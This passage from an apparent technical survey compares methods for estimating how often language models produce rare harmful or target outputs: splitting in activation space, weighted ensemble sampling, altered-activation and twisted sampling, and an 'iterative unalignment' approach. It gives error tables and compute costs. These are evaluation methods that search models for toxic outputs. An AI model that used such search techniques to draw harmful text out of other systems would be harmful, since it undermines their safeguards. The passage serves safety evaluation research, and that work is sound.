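Parulekar and Liu's splitting method requires a smooth space, which text is not, so they apply it to the activations. The program fits a probability distribution to 65,536 recorded activations. The distribution has heavier tails than a bell curve and treats the 512 directions, after rescaling, as independent. The program then takes 2,000 activations and subtracts the best competing score from the target's score for each. It keeps the 40% with the largest differences, copies them until there are 2,000 again, and moves each copy through 900 small random steps, rejecting any step that takes the difference below the current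 level, which is the cutoff for that 40%. It repeats this until the target outscores its competitors, then multiplies the surviving fractions together to estimate the probability. A probability of one in a billion requires about 23 levels.

Like generalised splitting on networks, the program needs no list of triggers. But it estimates the probability under the fitted distribution, and the model's real activations may follow a different one. Some of the activations it reaches may not correspond to any possible text.

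Parulekar and Liu measured how much the fit matters on 12 targets with hexadecimal inputs. With a bell curve, 92% of the estimates were at least 1,000 times too low. That share fell to 8% with the heavy-tailed distribution they adopted, and to zero with an even heavier tail. Because the random steps seemed to work well, Parulekar and Liu attribute the worst underestimates to the fit.

Repeating the simulation does not reveal this error. Across five runs on the same target, the estimates typically differed by a factor of 1.3 or less. Across targets, the average error had a standard deviation of 0.7 to 3.1 in base-10 logarithms, or factors of 5 to about 1,300. A confidence interval from the repeated runs would therefore be narrow and often far from the truth. In most of the reliability examples, more runs would eventually have found the missing path, but here they would make the estimate more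 precise without correcting it.

In exchange, the method holds up better as targets get rarer. These are the average losses on the four-layer model at α = 1.5:

| Reference probability | Recombination | Activation splitting |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 to 4.7 × 10⁻⁹ | 95 | 19 |
| 4.7 to 12 × 10⁻⁹ | 72 | 16 |
| 1.2 to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸ | 45 | 12 |
| 4.7 to 47 × 10⁻⁸ | 33 | 20 |
| above 4.7 × 10⁻⁷ | 9.9 | 31 |

Recombination's loss rises almost tenfold from the bottom row to the top, while splitting's loss shows no upward trend. Recombination is better for the most common targets.

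Computing time further weakens the case for splitting on those more common targets. On the two-layer model, one splitting estimate took 408 seconds, compared with 72 for the independent-token method, 132 for the random walk and 1.3 for recombination. The gap is larger in arithmetic operations, where one splitting estimate uses about as many as are needed for 8 million ordinary runs of the model. Those runs could be used to estimate the probabilities of all 256 targets at once. They would hit a target with a probability of one in 100,000 about 80 times, giving a relative error of 11%, but would almost certainly never hit one with a probability near one in a billion.

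### Splitting half-written texts

Liu and colleagues fix the prompt and study the randomness in the model's answer, which is sampled token by token. Their method, weighted ensemble sampling, comes from molecular simulation. It generates many texts in parallel, all with equal weight at the start, and pauses at several checkpoints to sort them into groups. Within each group, it randomly copies some texts and drops others so that every group has about the same number, then splits the group's total weight equally among its members.

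Suppose 1,000 half-written texts each have a weight of 0.001, and ten of them look likely to turn harmful. After the checkpoint, there are 500 copies in the promising group, each with a weight of 0.00002, and 500 texts in the other group, each with a weight of 0.00198. A harmful ending in the promising group adds only 0.00002 to the estimate, but there are 50 times as many chances for one to occur.

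The estimate is right on average for any grouping, because the copies of a text have, on average, the same total weight as the text had before. Grouping affects only the variance. Copying and dropping would add no variance if all the texts in a group had the same probability of ending in failure, which is the γ(x) of the first-step equations. Since γ(x) is unknown, Liu and colleagues group texts by the model's activations at first, when the score that defines harm is not yet very informative, and by that score later.

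They tested the method on a small story-writing model with a prompt for which about 12 in a million continuations are toxic. Each estimate used 14,336 samples. The table gives the standard deviation over repeated estimates divided by the reference probability, and the resulting gain over crude Monte Carlo with the same number of samples:

| Method | Relative error of one estimate | Estimates equal to zero | Gain |
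|---|---|---|---|
| Crude Monte Carlo (calculated) | 2.4 | 84% | 1 |
| Weighted ensemble, random groups | 5.6 | 91% | 0.18 |
| Weighted ensemble, harm score only | 3.9 | 6% | 0.38 |
| Weighted ensemble, activations then harm score | 1.6 | 3% | 2.2 |
| Altered-activation sampling | 3.0 | 11% | 0.6 |
| Twisted sequential Monte Carlo | 3.5 | 13% | 0.5 |

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* uses altered-activation sampling, which can draw the first tokens from the altered model and the rest from the original. This limits the spread of the weights, much as Path-ZVA does outside the region it has explored. Twisted sequential Monte Carlo trains a helper function to steer the sampling. Liu and colleagues do not report a gain for these two methods, so the values shown are inferred from the spread of their estimates.

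Almost every method fixed the problem of zeros, but only one clearly beat crude Monte Carlo. A few very large weights can hurt accuracy as much as many zeros. The best gain was a factor of about two, much smaller than the factor of about a million for cut-based sampling on the dodecahedron at ε = 0.01, where failure was about six times rarer.

On Llama-3.1-8B, a larger model, harmful answers were not very rare. In one category, about one answer in 400 was harmful, so the chance that five batches of 1,024 ordinary samples would all miss them was about one in 370,000. Twisted sequential Monte Carlo returned zero all five times, so its steering or its copying of samples must have lost harmful answers that plain sampling would have found. Weighted ensemble sampling with activations estimated 3.1 in 1,000, against a reference of 2.5 in 1,000.

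Liu and colleagues also tested whether old samples could be reused after the definition of harm changed. They lowered the toxicity threshold for another prompt, which raised the reference probability from 4.4 × 10⁻⁵ to 2.9 × 10⁻⁴. Altered-activation sampling gave an estimate 58% too low, because it had concentrated on the original failures and rarely produced the new ones. One version of weighted ensemble sampling came within 2% of the reference. Its texts all come from the original model, so no kind of failure is systematically missing.

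### Other sampling distributions

*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, by Yang and colleagues, uses a retrained copy of the model as the sampling distribution. For events rarer than one in ten million, it reports an average gain of more than 800 over crude Monte Carlo, with training time included.

Dorman and colleagues sampled complete texts from distributions tilted towards extreme values of a chosen measure, such as how hard the text is to read. At each step, their program cut the current text at a random point, had the model write a new ending, and accepted or rejected the result. Combining samples from ten strengths of tilt in each direction gave estimates for texts far rarer than any in 4.2 million ordinary samples, using about as many tokens as those samples did. But a program that changes one text at a time can miss an isolated group of failures. When Yang and colleagues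 tried this method on events with verified probabilities below about one in 100,000, it found none of them.

### Proofs and reference values

None of these papers proves that its estimator has a bounded relative error. Liu and colleagues come closest to the theory of the earlier sections by proving that their estimate is unbiased, and that it approaches the true value and becomes normally distributed as the number of texts grows. But these results are for a fixed model and event. A bounded relative error requires the variance to fall at least as fast as the square of the probability as the event becomes rarer, and their variance formula does not ensure this. The ideal algorithm for splitting on activations is unbiased only for the fitted distribution.

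None of the papers checks its estimates against exhaustive enumeration either. Their reference values come from sampling, and some are based on very few failures. The toxic-story reference comes from 1,048,576 texts, of which only about 13 were toxic, so its relative error is about 28%. Liu and colleagues report that the average estimate was within 1% of this reference for their closest variant and within 10.5% for twisted sequential Monte Carlo. The reference is too uncertain to show which average is nearer the truth.
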